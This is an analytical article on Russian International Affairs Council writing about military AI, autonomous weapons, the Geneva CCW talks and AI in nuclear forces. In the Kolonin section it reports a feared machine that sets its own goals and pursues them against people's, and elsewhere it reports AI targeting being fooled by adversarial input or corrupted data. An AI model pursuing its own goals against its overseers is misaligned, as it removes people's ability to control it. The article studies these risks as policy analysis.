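# Russian International Affairs Council writing on military AI and autonomous weapons, 2017 to 2022

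## The council and the Geneva talks

The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC) is a foreign-policy think tank in Moscow. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered its creation in 2010, and the Russian Foreign Ministry was one of its founders. Between 2017 and 2022 RIAC published a working paper on artificial intelligence (AI) and several commentaries on autonomous weapons and nuclear forces. During those years, diplomats in Geneva were discussing whether to create new rules for weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, and Russia was among the states that opposed a treaty.

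### RIAC and the Russian state

RIAC's *General Information* traces the council to presidential decree No. 59-rp of 2 February 2010 and describes it as a link between the state, scholars, business and civil society. RIAC's *Russian International Affairs Council set to work* names five founders: the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Education and Science, the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, and the news agency Interfax. The first General Assembly met in the Foreign Ministry's Reception House on 20 July, evidently in 2011, since the director general announced projects there for 2011 and 2012. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov read an address from Medvedev that gave the council the mission of promoting international studies in Russia, improving the training of specialists and arranging cooperation between Russian research organisations and foreign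 think tanks.

Reports from 2010 give two reasons for the decree. According to The Barents Observer, in *Kremlin establishes new foreign policy body*, Medvedev thought the Foreign Ministry was slow, inefficient and short of analytical capacity, and wanted an alternative platform for discussing policy. Ćwiek-Karpowicz (2010), in *Development of Public Diplomacy in Russia*, a bulletin of the Polish Institute of International Affairs, described RIAC as one of two new institutions meant to amplify Russia's voice in international debate. These reasons are compatible, since a president could want the same experts to provide better advice at home and be better advocates abroad.

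RIAC later described both purposes at the back of *International and Social Consequences of Using Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2018), a collection by Karelov, Karlyuk and colleagues that is usually called Working Paper 44. It says it develops practical recommendations for the Russian organisations, ministries and agencies that deal with foreign policy, and calls itself an active participant in public diplomacy, presenting the Russian view of global problems at international venues.

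Igor Ivanov, the president, and Andrey Kortunov, the director general, led the council throughout this period. Ivanov had been foreign minister from 1998 to 2004 and then secretary of Russia's Security Council until 2007. Kortunov came from academia. He had been deputy director of the Academy of Sciences' institute for the study of the United States and Canada in the mid-1990s, and the Wilson Center's biographical note *Andrey Kortunov* also lists two professorships in the United States.

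Working Paper 44 carries a disclaimer on its imprint page that the opinions are solely the authors' personal views and research positions and may not coincide with RIAC's view. This is good evidence that the paper should not be quoted as RIAC policy, still less as Russian policy. It is weaker evidence of editorial freedom, because authors can hold personal views and still know which views would embarrass their employer. Ivanov was the paper's editor-in-chief. Nikolai Markotkin, one of its five authors, was also one of its production editors, and his job at RIAC was to manage relations with the media and government bodies.

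The founding documents show that the state created RIAC and expected to use its advice, but nothing in them suggests that the Foreign Ministry read RIAC's drafts. A president dissatisfied with the ministry would also have had little use for an adviser who only repeated its position.

The council's funding suggests that it depended on the state, though the evidence is thin. Before the council began work, Ćwiek-Karpowicz expected most of its funding to come from the federal budget, while The Barents Observer reported plans for the budget to cover part of it.

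The personal ties at the top are better documented, and they lasted. On RIAC's tenth anniversary in December 2021, Lavrov was chairman of its Board of Trustees, and the defence minister, Sergey Shoigu, sent congratulations. RIAC's *Presidium* currently includes a deputy foreign minister and the Kremlin's press secretary, Dmitry Peskov. A council with such trustees was unlikely to campaign against Russian policy. Only a comparison of the texts with Russia's statements can show whether an individual author could depart from that policy on a technical subject.

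### Foreign contacts and a small body of writing

RIAC's public work on AI began in early 2018. It helped organise a session on AI and global security at OpenTalks.AI, a conference held in Moscow on 7–9 February that RIAC called the largest AI forum in Russia. One of the session's two themes was the ethical use of AI to avoid a new arms race. The speakers included Kortunov; the American investor Esther Dyson, then a director of the Russian internet company Yandex; and Olga Afanasjeva, chief operating officer of the research company GoodAI. RIAC's programme director, Ivan Timofeev, moderated.

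Afanasjeva's slides, which the organisers put online on 1 March 2018, establish the year of the conference. In *Solving the AI Race*, Afanasjeva (2018) presented a contest with $15,000 in prizes for proposals to reduce the dangers of a race towards very powerful AI. She warned that developers in a hurry might neglect safety procedures or agreements, and that a select few might keep the benefits. Her subject was a race among developers of general AI, not the weapons under discussion in Geneva, but the worry that competition reduces caution also applies to armies.

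A more specialised meeting followed in Beijing on 6–7 September 2018, when the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations and a Swedish partner, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), invited specialists to discuss how machine learning and autonomy might affect nuclear risk and strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first. SIPRI counted more than 35 participants, including soldiers, lawyers, diplomats and engineers. They worked through scenarios for places such as the South China Sea and the Korean Peninsula. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation, funded the project.

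Three people represented RIAC: Markotkin, the Asia specialist Vasily Kashin, and Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, another Russian think tank. RIAC reported that the meeting produced joint recommendations for preventing incidents and escalation between nuclear powers, whereas SIPRI mentioned only findings that would go into a final report in 2019.

RIAC held its own conference in Moscow on 6 November 2018 and presented Working Paper 44 there. One of the three sessions dealt with security, including AI in conventional weapons and lethal autonomous systems. The opening speakers show how closely business and the state mixed at such events. One of them, Andrey Kolosovsky, was simultaneously a director at Microsoft Russia, a Russian ambassador and a member of RIAC.

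The contacts continued through 2019. On 11 September, Markotkin lectured on AI in the world economy and international security at a Beijing seminar organised by the Chinese analytical centre Huayu. According to RIAC's *Impact of New Technologies on International Relations Discussed in Beijing* (2019), he focused on the risks of using AI to modernise strategic (long-range nuclear) weapons. On 29 October, RIAC hosted a lecture on AI and human rights by Steve Crown, a vice president and deputy general counsel of Microsoft. Markotkin chaired the event, and Crown discussed responsible development and the ethical principles that protect human rights.

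RIAC's contributors on military AI and autonomous weapons knew the Western and Chinese discussion at first hand. They had encountered it in settings such as ethics lectures and scenario exercises, which rarely required anyone to say whether Russia should sign a treaty.

RIAC published little on military AI and autonomous weapons. Working Paper 44 is a 60-page booklet in Russian with a print run of 350 copies, and weapons are only one of its subjects. There are also a few commentaries on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear forces, including Markotkin's. RIAC's English-language page for its AI project lists ten texts: six analyses, two columns, an interview and a comment. Several of them cover other topics, such as Russia's lag in very large neural networks or the malicious use of AI by criminals and propagandists. With so few texts, readers can easily mistake one author's opinion for a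 school of thought.

### The Convention and its expert group

The Geneva talks take place under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its full title, as given in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), refers to weapons "Which May be Deemed to be Excessively Injurious or to Have Indiscriminate Effects". The Convention contains general provisions, and the restrictions are in separate protocols, now five in total, each covering one kind of weapon. According to SIPRI, the Convention's members, called the High Contracting Parties, meet once a year and hold a larger Review Conference every fifth year. There were 128 members in 2026.

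The parties to the CCW held informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and April 2016. The PIR Center notes in *Chapter 7. Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024) that the mandate for these meetings named no outcome beyond a better understanding of the weapons. The last meeting recommended more formal discussions, and the Fifth Review Conference, held in Geneva from 12 to 16 December 2016, agreed. Its Decision 1 created an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts to examine new technologies related to lethal autonomous weapons, "open-ended" meaning that any party could join. The group could consider regulation, prohibition or no further action.

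Observers disagreed about what the decision would lead to. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban*, welcomed the vote of 89 nations as a step towards prohibition. There were precedents, since earlier expert groups had led to negotiations on new protocols, and in 1995 the CCW's members had banned blinding lasers pre-emptively. The legal website Just Security, in *CCW Review Conference*, noted that the group would have ten days of meetings in 2017 and thought regulation unlikely. Ten years later there was still no protocol, mainly for a procedural reason.

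The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a text that all the others want. The rule applies first when the expert group adopts its report and again when the parties decide what to do with it. An objector seldom needs to refuse openly, because the states that want a result start weakening their own text as soon as they know an objection is coming.

At the Review Conference of November 2026, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a detailed account of how the draft's wording changed in its last days, though his publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening the operative passages were in square brackets, marking them as disputed. "Protocol" was weakened to "instrument". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft still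 contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference was gone. The conference agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus, without committing to binding rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), any deal under the consensus rule was likely to rest on a low common denominator.

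The rule can still be defended because it keeps the states that build such weapons in the talks. A treaty without them would mostly bind countries that have nothing to give up. The PIR Center, whose chapter is sympathetic to Moscow's position, prefers the CCW to other venues because it combines humanitarian law with arms control and so gives a more balanced picture of what governments think.

### The terms in dispute

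The delegates have never agreed on a definition of "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), the UN's working name for the weapons under discussion. According to SIPRI's yearbook for 2018, civil society groups commonly use the term for weapons that can select and attack targets, including people, without the direct involvement of a human operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons by their "critical functions" and counts any system that can select and attack targets without human intervention, which includes some weapons already in service. Russia has proposed a much narrower definition, limited to unmanned systems that work without any participation of an operator and "are not munitions".

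The two definitions differ on loitering munitions, which are drones with built-in warheads that circle over an area until they find something to hit. The Red Cross definition includes those whose own sensors pick the target, while the Russian one excludes them because they are munitions. A state that defines LAWS narrowly enough can support strict rules for them without giving up any weapons it already has.

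Many of those who want new rules focus on how much control humans must keep. They usually propose "meaningful human control", a standard requiring people to have real control over each use of force. According to the PIR Center, Human Rights Watch demanded in a 2012 report that states prohibit autonomous weapons that need no such control. What the standard requires depends on how "meaningful" is defined. A soldier who looks at each target and approves it has control under any definition, but this is less clear for a commander who gives a drone a search area and a type of target in the morning and learns in the afternoon what it struck.

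Both terms rest on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which binds every party to a war whatever weapons it uses. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and direct force only at military targets. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. They must also take precautions to limit that harm. Autonomous weapons make each of these duties harder to assign. Software that can recognise a rifle may still fail to recognise that the man holding it is surrendering. Proportionality is harder still, because there is no formula for weighing the military value of destroying a bridge against the harm to people living next to it. Someone must either make that judgement before the weapon is launched or leave it to the machine.

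No major delegation denies that international humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but delegations disagree about whether it is enough. Supporters of new rules often appeal to the Martens Clause, named after the Russian jurist Fyodor Martens, which brings the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" into the legal assessment of a weapon. They argue that if most people find it abhorrent for a machine to decide to kill, that in itself counts in law. The PIR Center replies that humanity and conscience cannot be the sole and sufficient ground for banning a particular type of weapon. Russia and several other states go further and hold that the existing rules already cover autonomous weapons and need no adaptation.

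## The 2018 working paper: a ban, an arms race and lost jobs

Working Paper 44 takes a different view of the law. According to its unsigned introduction, treaties control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but the development of military AI remains in a "grey zone" of international law. This claim concerns only the development of weapons, whereas the law of armed conflict mainly governs their use. A state can therefore accept that its commanders must always spare civilians and still find no treaty written specifically for the AI it builds.

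According to the introduction, the great powers distrust one another, so an AI arms race is a real danger, and states are too tempted by better weapons to take humanitarian considerations seriously. Of the five authors, only Anton Kolonin asks for a ban on autonomous weapons. Dmitry Sheftelovich gives reasons for limits, Sergey Karelov predicts an arms race, and Maxim Karlyuk and Nikolai Markotkin write about civilian matters.

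### Weapons that already choose targets

Sheftelovich, a specialist in autonomous decision-making at the Technical University of Dortmund, wrote the opening chapter, which is mostly a primer. He separates "weak" AI, which solves one narrow kind of problem, from "strong" AI, which could do at least what an adult human can. The boundary between the two shifts over time. At the start of 2016, he writes, people thought the board game Go required strong AI, but they came to see it as a problem for weak AI after the program AlphaGo beat the champion that March.

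His military examples are all weak AI, and some of the weapons were already in service. Short-range air and missile defences leave people out of the decision because human operators react too slowly. Modern anti-ship missiles fired in a salvo can divide the targets among themselves by importance. The next step is a robotic vehicle that recognises a target, tracks it and decides to strike. According to Sheftelovich, the leading countries had research projects on such vehicles for land, surface and underwater use by the end of 2017.

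These examples help to explain why the Geneva talks had produced no mutual commitments by early 2018. Delegates struggled to define an autonomous combat system, a plausible definition would cover air defences that armies already relied on, and governments did not want to give up a promising technology. Sheftelovich lists these as separate causes, but they overlap because a broad definition would include weapons that states intend to keep.

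Stop Killer Robots wanted a complete ban for ethical reasons. Sheftelovich thinks the case for control goes well beyond ethics, and he bases much of it on strategic stability. He says autonomous systems could make a conflict escalate beyond anyone's control. He does not describe how, but his air-defence example suggests this could happen if the systems on both sides fire faster than people can react, leaving neither government time to discover that the first shot was a mistake.

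He also argues that nobody can control the export of program code as tightly as that of a cruise missile, because the same algorithms have many civilian uses. Other states can notice a missile sale, and the missile's physical design limits its range. Governments that tried to restrict the research itself, or even ban publication, would meet resistance from scientists, who depend on international cooperation and large conferences.

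The export argument is a good reason to worry about the spread of autonomous weapons, but it is also a problem for supporters of a treaty. Treaty inspectors would face the same difficulty as export officials, because a drone that waits for a person's approval may differ from an autonomous one only in its software. Sheftelovich does not recommend a particular rule.

He also describes technical weaknesses in machine learning, though he does not apply them to weapons. A program trained to sort objects into known classes can fail on an object outside them, and small changes to its input can cause errors. He cites experiments in which harmless-looking glasses fooled face recognition and changes invisible to people made a program mistake a panda for a monkey. An enemy could try similar tricks on a targeting system, and civilians could trigger such errors by accident.

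### Kolonin's call for a ban

Kolonin teaches at Novosibirsk State University and develops AI systems. His chapter draws on several AI conferences held in Prague in August 2018. Its tone is much more alarmed than that of the introduction, which dismisses popular fears of an AI apocalypse as groundless.

He names six threats. The first is that building LAWS doesn't take a very advanced machine, only an autonomous system that processes a lot of data quickly. His simplest example is an assassination drone made on a 3D printer, in bulk or in small home-made batches. The second threat is that a rival state acquires weapons with more adaptive AI and faster reactions. The third, which follows from the second, is that states race to make their autonomous weapons more intelligent, as the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem had predicted decades earlier.

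The fourth threat is a machine that sets its own goals and pursues ones that conflict with people's. It could be an industrial or household system as well as a weapon. Such a machine would be faster than people, handle more information and predict events better, so it would have more ways to achieve its goals. Kolonin thinks the scale of this danger is still poorly understood.

His last two threats are social. Automation could let a small minority control production and make most other people redundant. Global data networks that make decisions on their own could also affect society in ways nobody can predict from experience. He cites China's social credit system as an experiment with unknown consequences.

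Kolonin argues that deep neural networks make AI systems harder to control because people can't verify a decision before the machine carries it out or analyse it afterwards. In a weapon, this would make it harder for a commander to judge whether an attack is lawful and for an investigator to establish later why it went wrong.

Kolonin lists an international ban on LAWS first among his remedies. In RIAC's English version of the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence: A Blessing or a Threat for Humanity?*, he calls his measures "absolutely necessary" and asks for international steps to "enforce such a ban". The Russian text refers instead to international monitoring of compliance, which is closer to verification than enforcement.

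Kolonin's proposal was contrary to Russian policy. In August 2018, Foreign Ministry sources told the newspaper Kommersant that Russia opposed a ban, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Opposes Killer Robot Ban, Media Reports* (2018). RIAC nevertheless published the proposal in two languages, with a former foreign minister as editor-in-chief of the Russian edition.

However, the proposal is only one sentence long, and Kolonin does not define LAWS or say who would inspect what. Some of his other measures might help inspectors, especially state support for AI that can explain its decisions and international rules that open algorithms to independent audit. But he also wants developers to release their code to everyone, which could help makers of home-made drones as much as auditors. He has a personal interest in this part of the programme, since his examples of open or decentralised AI are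 Aigents, a project he founded, and SingularityNET, where he is an architect.

### Karelov's arms race

Karelov, a technology entrepreneur and chairman of the League of Independent IT Experts, wrote the longest chapter, about a third of the booklet. He took his main term from *AI Nationalism*, a June 2018 essay in which the investor Ian Hogarth predicted that continued rapid progress in machine learning would produce a new kind of geopolitics. Karelov writes as if this had already begun.

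He uses "AI nationalism" to mean that governments put their own economic and military interests ahead of international cooperation, and "AI nationalisation" to mean combining the resources of the state and private companies to gain an advantage over other countries. Governments had produced more than 20 national AI plans by the end of August 2018, and he claims to find both trends in all of them. China, the United States, India, Britain and France had gone furthest, announcing both a nationalist course and military AI programmes.

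Karelov attributes the rush to what soldiers and politicians expected of AI. They thought it could improve almost every industry, as electricity had, and might produce entirely new types of weapon. Some officers also believed it could solve the problem of nuclear deterrence in their favour by letting them shoot faster than the enemy. Karelov admits that these hopes extrapolate from recent progress and go well beyond what AI could do at the time. He does not think this makes the race less dangerous, because an arms race eventually sustains itself, and governments would need much time and effort to stop it even if AI fell short of their expectations.

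Karelov forecasts that globalisation may give way to "global balkanisation". Countries that fall behind would become "AI colonies" and supply the leaders with data, as earlier colonies supplied gold and silver. The leaders' arms race could then end in a great war, after which people would fight the next war with sticks and stones, or it could produce strong AI that removes both sides because it has no use for them. He considers war far more likely.

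Karelov describes the start of the race in detail but hardly explains how it leads to either ending. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a nuclear arms race for decades without fighting a great war, and they negotiated limits during that time. He does not say why governments could not do the same with AI.

He compares the two leaders using an index of AI potential based on a 2018 report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The index is the simple average of four components, each an average of one to three percentage figures, mostly shares of a world total.

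| Component | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | about 17 | about 33 |

The hardware figures combine each country's share of semiconductor production (4 per cent for China, 50 per cent for the United States) with its share of funding for makers of programmable chips (7.6 and 42.4 per cent). The data component is cruder because it uses only each country's share of the world's mobile phone users.

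On this measure the United States was almost twice as strong as China, but hardware, meaning chips, accounts for about two thirds of the gap. Without it, the scores would be roughly 28 for the United States and 21 for China. The ranking also depends on weighting the components equally. Anyone who thinks data matters most, as Karelov suggests later in the chapter, would put China ahead.

Karelov prefers the estimate of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to the American Congress. The commission used evidence from a March 2017 hearing to compare the two countries in nine advanced technologies, and rated them about equal in AI. Karelov calls the Oxford report good but civilian, and he thinks it misses three military factors. China gives autonomous systems and AI the highest priority in its long-term weapons plans. It wants to overtake the American military by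 skipping stages of development. It also intends to use AI to develop "trump card" weapons faster, which strike a stronger enemy where it is most vulnerable. His example is a swarm of tiny drones that disables an aircraft carrier.

These reasons do not establish that China had reached parity by 2018, because they describe its priorities and intentions, which might make it likely to catch up later. The commission based its rating on criteria as civilian as the figures in the index, not on secret military knowledge. The criteria, listed in a note under the ranking, were the number of companies, market share, research funding, patents, publications and citations.

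Karelov is careless with at least one date. He writes that Google announced on 1 June 2018 that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, an American military programme for classifying drone images, after about 4,000 employees signed a petition. In his account, Elon Musk and others asked colleagues in July to pledge not to build lethal autonomous weapons, and then in August 116 AI figures signed a letter urging the United Nations to ban them. But his own footnotes date that letter to August 2017.

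Because of this mistake, Karelov presents a letter written before the Google dispute as the latest step in a growing protest during the summer of 2018. He adds that the UN was still silent. The Group of Governmental Experts had already begun its work by then. He also says that a NATO adviser, Sandro Gaycken, answered by calling Silicon Valley developers "naive hippies".

Karelov divides the world into two leaders and future colonies, but Russia fits neither group easily. He calls it a "special outsider", borrowing the idea from an article by the American scholar Michael Horowitz about how countries outside the lead might gain an advantage in military AI. He adds that Russia tends to answer stronger rivals asymmetrically and still has much of the Soviet scientific inheritance, so it might combine AI with hypersonic weapons or electronic jamming. He offers no figures for Russia and says the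 question needs a separate study.

### Liability, jobs and Russia's prospects

Karlyuk, a legal researcher at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, discusses who should pay when a machine that learns from experience causes harm its makers could not foresee. Courts might treat the machine like an animal, a company or a dangerous object such as a car, and he finds difficulties with each analogy. He suggests that making programmers or users liable may be more effective, though this could slow innovation. He does not discuss weapons.

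Markotkin worked at RIAC and was also a postgraduate student at a sociological research centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences. His chapter, whose title means "Brave New World without Work", is about automation and employment. He reviews the usual forecasts, including an Oxford estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk of automation within 20 years, and expects rich countries to adapt eventually. Poorer countries may suffer more, because automation allows companies to move factories back to rich ones.

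Markotkin thinks Russia faces similar risks. Many Russians do routine, low-skilled work, and labour productivity is less than half the American level. Universities mainly train engineers to maintain machines, although automation threatens these jobs more than those of engineers who design new machines. Millions of clerks and officials could also lose their jobs. Automation in Russia may use more primitive technology than in the West, but Markotkin expects its social effects to be harsher because trade unions are weak and much employment is informal.

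He thinks taxes on robots or a universal basic income would not be enough. He wants Russia to reform technical education, retrain workers and support the most vulnerable groups, drawing on its experience with towns that lost their only large factory. Otherwise, he warns, Russia could become a "reservation for yesterday's technologies". This is frank criticism from someone whose job included contact with the government, but it concerns economic policy, and the chapter does not discuss Russia's position in Geneva.

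The Carnegie Endowment published *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* in 2020 and credits it to Markotkin and the journalist Elena Chernenko. They conclude that Russia had no chance of catching up with the United States and China in AI, even if it made AI its highest priority, but that in favourable conditions it could still become a serious player and lead in certain areas.

Their figures support the first part of this judgement. Russia had three of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, compared with 228 in China and 117 in the United States. One database listed 168 Russian AI start-ups and 6,903 American ones, though the authors warn that some of these companies were 20 or 30 years old. A proposed plan called for spending 244 billion roubles by 2024, about $3.3 billion at the exchange rate used in the article. That was comparable to British or German plans, but the American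 government had allocated $4.9 billion to AI research for 2020 alone.

The evidence for Russia's strength in military AI is weaker. Markotkin and Chernenko call it one of the country's strongest AI sectors but admit that secrecy makes it hard to assess. They rely largely on official statements, such as a general's estimate that the army had more than 1,900 drones in 2018, which does not show how much any of them can do without an operator.

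The favourable conditions did not develop. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, writes that the war in Ukraine, Western sanctions and the emigration of specialists have widened Russia's technological gap. Russian AI products such as GigaChat mainly serve the domestic market, especially the state. Kiselev blames weak property rights and the concentration of political power, problems that more spending on computers would not solve. His account is strong evidence against the hope that Russia would become a serious player in AI generally, but because he writes about the commercial sector, it does not settle Karelov's speculation about particular weapons.

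The 2020 article also seems to contain the only published passage on LAWS under Markotkin's name. He and Chernenko report that Russia considers international limits premature because there are no agreed terms and, in its view, no such weapons yet. They attribute this position partly to Russia's belief that it is a leader in AI and robotics. They write that Russia opposes a ban because of efforts to lobby for the domestic defence industry, and that most countries that produce unmanned vehicles behave in much the same way.

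Markotkin and Chernenko also mention that similar discussions had led to bans on cluster bombs and anti-personnel mines, but states adopted those bans in separate treaties, outside the CCW and its consensus rule. They do not say whether Russia should accept a ban on LAWS.

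## Commentaries on existing law and nuclear stability

Markotkin had published on LAWS before the 2020 Carnegie article. On 28 September 2018, three weeks after the SIPRI meeting in Beijing, RIAC published his account of it under a Russian title meaning "Close Encounters of the Third Millennium". He wrote that autonomous weapons and AI were still in a "grey area" of international law, and he wanted states to develop a legal framework quickly. Vadim Kozyulin, who had attended the same meeting, denied in an article RIAC published on 1 November that the law had gaps that urgently needed repair.

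Kozyulin was at the PIR Center, independent of the Foreign Ministry, when he wrote the article for RIAC in 2018. RIAC's page now describes him as head of a research centre at the ministry's Diplomatic Academy, which makes the article look like the work of a government employee. He had moved to the academy by December 2021, when he spoke at a Red Cross round table. The programme, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also notes that he had once worked at the Soviet and Russian foreign ministries, so he already knew the ministry when he wrote for RIAC.

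### Kozyulin's case for existing law

Kozyulin sorts the threats from LAWS into three groups: people may lose control over the use of weapons, strategic stability may suffer, and leaders may have too little time for strategic decisions.

When he discusses human control, Kozyulin mostly reports other people's fears and does not say how many he shares. Campaigners and well-known figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk thought that fully autonomous weapons would probably break international humanitarian law and leave nobody clearly liable for unlawful attacks. Critics added that a machine lacks the sympathy that sometimes stops a soldier from firing.

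He is much firmer about the law. He writes that existing norms already contain an "exhaustive list of rules and restrictions in warfare", so it would be a mistake to think that LAWS have exposed gaps that states must fill immediately. He cites Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity then apply to the weapon's use, as does the prohibition on causing excessive suffering. For anything the treaties leave out, he relies on the Martens Clause, whose "laws of humanity" he connects with the human rights documents of 1948 and 1966.

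For a drone that picks its own targets, this would mean the government must first find out whether the drone can distinguish soldiers from civilians. If it can't, the government may not use it where civilians are at risk.

The government building the drone also checks whether it is lawful, and Kozyulin himself reports the objection to this. International experts fear that states will interpret their duties in their own favour and neglect human dignity, and they conclude that humanitarian law needs more detailed rules for LAWS. Kozyulin doesn't answer them, but writes "Whatever the case may be" and turns to the ten possible principles that came out of the Geneva consultations in August 2018. He treats two as the most important: military AI must comply with humanitarian law, and a human must always be liable. Neither answers the objection, because neither gives anyone the power to correct a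 government that interprets the law in its own favour.

His claim that the rules are exhaustive is also hard to reconcile with the Martens Clause, which exists because treaties do not cover every case. But he denies only that the gaps need to be filled immediately, so his position allows for new rules later. He ends by warning that military AI could open Pandora's box and says this should be prevented in advance, but he doesn't say how.

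Kozyulin's view of the law was close to the official Russian position that existing rules suffice. Five days after his article appeared, RIAC presented the working paper that contained Kolonin's call for a ban.

### Crisis stability and arms race stability

Kozyulin defines strategic stability as the absence of any incentive to strike first, a definition he takes from a declaration the Soviet Union and the United States made at their Washington summit in June 1990. In *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (2020), Karasev treats the same declaration as the point at which the two superpowers agreed on what the term meant.

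Kozyulin finds two ideas in the declaration, crisis stability and arms race stability. Crisis stability means that neither side has a serious opportunity or incentive to launch a nuclear first strike, even in a crisis. It depends largely on whether each side's weapons would survive an attack, because a government that could still retaliate does not need to strike first. Arms race stability is high when neither side sees much to gain from enlarging its arsenal.

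He thinks military AI could upset stability on any definition. Several of his examples clearly concern crises, though he doesn't sort them under the two headings. One example is the "left-of-launch" strategy, which uses cyberattacks and electronic jamming to disable missiles before they leave their launchers. In a 2019 RIAC commentary, Dmitry Stefanovich, a research fellow at the Academy of Sciences' Institute of World Economy and International Relations, explained that a government that fears such an attack may decide to use its weapons early in a conflict, while they still work.

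Kozyulin also expects technology to blur the line between nuclear and conventional war. A precise, low-yield nuclear bomb such as the American B61-12 could perform battlefield missions, while non-nuclear weapons could take over strategic ones. He thinks hypersonic vehicles, which are good at penetrating defences, would lower the threshold for nuclear conflict.

Kozyulin's other examples concern the arms race. Some senior Pentagon strategists had said that autonomous robots could secure global military dominance, which gives every rival a reason to build its own. The United States had more than 20,000 unmanned vehicles, including several hundred strike drones, and some experts thought China had about as many. Britain, Israel, Turkey, Iran and Japan were also competing for the drone market. He expects the components and software to spread widely, including to non-state armed groups.

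Much of this evidence is about modern weapons in general. Accurate bombs and fast missiles don't necessarily choose their own targets, and pilots on the ground may be flying any of those 20,000 vehicles. The selection is also one-sided, since nearly all the weapons programmes he names are American and his list of drone makers omits Russia. He doesn't mention Poseidon, the Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that Vladimir Putin had announced that March. According to Markotkin, Poseidon worried the foreign participants at the Beijing meeting, some of whom thought that nuclear-armed drones could start a new arms race.

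Karasev, who cites Kozyulin, gives a more balanced account. If autonomous sea drones could find nuclear submarines, a first strike would become more attractive, because submarines are valuable for being hard to find. But Russia's posture allows it to launch on warning of an attack, before enemy missiles arrive, and better analysis of sensor data could make a mistaken launch less likely. Karasev also points out that there was still no serious evidence that the proposed military uses of AI would work as well as expected. The effect on stability thus depends on the particular system, and Kozyulin gives too little detail to support his more general pessimism.

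### Shorter warnings and automated retaliation

His argument about time is more closely tied to AI. Like Sheftelovich on air defence, he thinks people are too slow, and he expects armed forces to give computers more of the work. Besides Project Maven, he cites two American programmes, Diamond Shield, which is meant to filter information for air and missile defence commanders, and COMPASS, which analyses behaviour in conflicts that fall short of war. He fears that together such systems could leave people with only a button to press to approve the machine's decision. Like Kolonin, he points out that neural networks can't explain their results, so the person asked to approve a decision may have no good reason to refuse.

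Kozyulin concedes that satellites and other sensors have made the world more transparent and can give governments more time by warning of threats before they materialise.

Markotkin writes that AI in an early warning system, which detects missile launches, might at first give commanders extra minutes to decide whether to retaliate. The other side would then look for faster ways to deliver its own weapons, and commanders could lose those minutes again. He calls this an "acceleration race" and thinks it could eventually force states to automate the decision to retaliate. Weaker nuclear powers might do so sooner because they feel more vulnerable. His argument is better than Kozyulin's because he explains why governments might automate a decision that none of them wants to give to a machine.

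### Stefanovich on Russia's nuclear forces

RIAC published Stefanovich's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* on 6 May 2019, according to Karasev. Stefanovich writes about Russian programmes and uses Russian military publications, whereas Kozyulin draws his examples mainly from American programmes. He starts with the official encyclopaedia of the Strategic Missile Forces, which already had an entry on AI in military affairs. The entry lists decision support, missile guidance and expert systems, which are programs that apply stored specialist knowledge to practical problems.

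Some of the uses he describes are mundane. In 2015 Russian military researchers proposed an automated logistics system for units with mobile intercontinental missiles. They estimated that it would make communications more stable under jamming and reduce the amount of information units had to send. In 2018 others described a neural network that predicts the remaining working life of a missile system's components. Such predictions matter to a force that repeatedly extends the service lives of its old missiles.

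The researchers tested the maintenance model in a full-scale experiment, but only on air-conditioning equipment. Stefanovich still expects such models to be very effective at keeping missiles ready and saving money. The experiment only weakly supports this, because a missile may stand unused for years and then have to work once, and its components may age and fail in ways that an air conditioner's do not.

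In early warning, he expects AI to estimate the scale and source of an attack, the enemy's possible intentions and the likely damage. If Russia retaliated, AI could help commanders move forces out of danger and plan the strike. In all of these tasks, AI would support a human decision.

The exception would be Perimeter, the Soviet-built nuclear retaliation system also known as Dead Hand. Stefanovich considers it only theoretically possible that Perimeter could order a launch autonomously, and says a human always remains in the chain of decision. He prefers to see the system as an additional command circuit for the nuclear forces. But he also writes that full automation is technically feasible, and that giving machines advance authority to launch "may well return to the agenda" if strategic stability deteriorates quickly.

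He worries more that officers might remain involved at every stage but form their views solely from a machine's conclusions. An enemy could then influence the decision without attacking any missiles, by corrupting the data the machine relies on.

An interview that RIAC published on 19 March 2020 supports this fear, though it concerns weapons operators in general. In it, Tatyana Kanunnikova spoke to Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons. According to the summary in *Man against machine* (Lipova, 2021), Sharkey thinks operators usually accept the computer's recommendation. When short of time, they ignore ambiguous information and suppress their doubts, so the power to stop a weapon does not guarantee that anyone will use it well.

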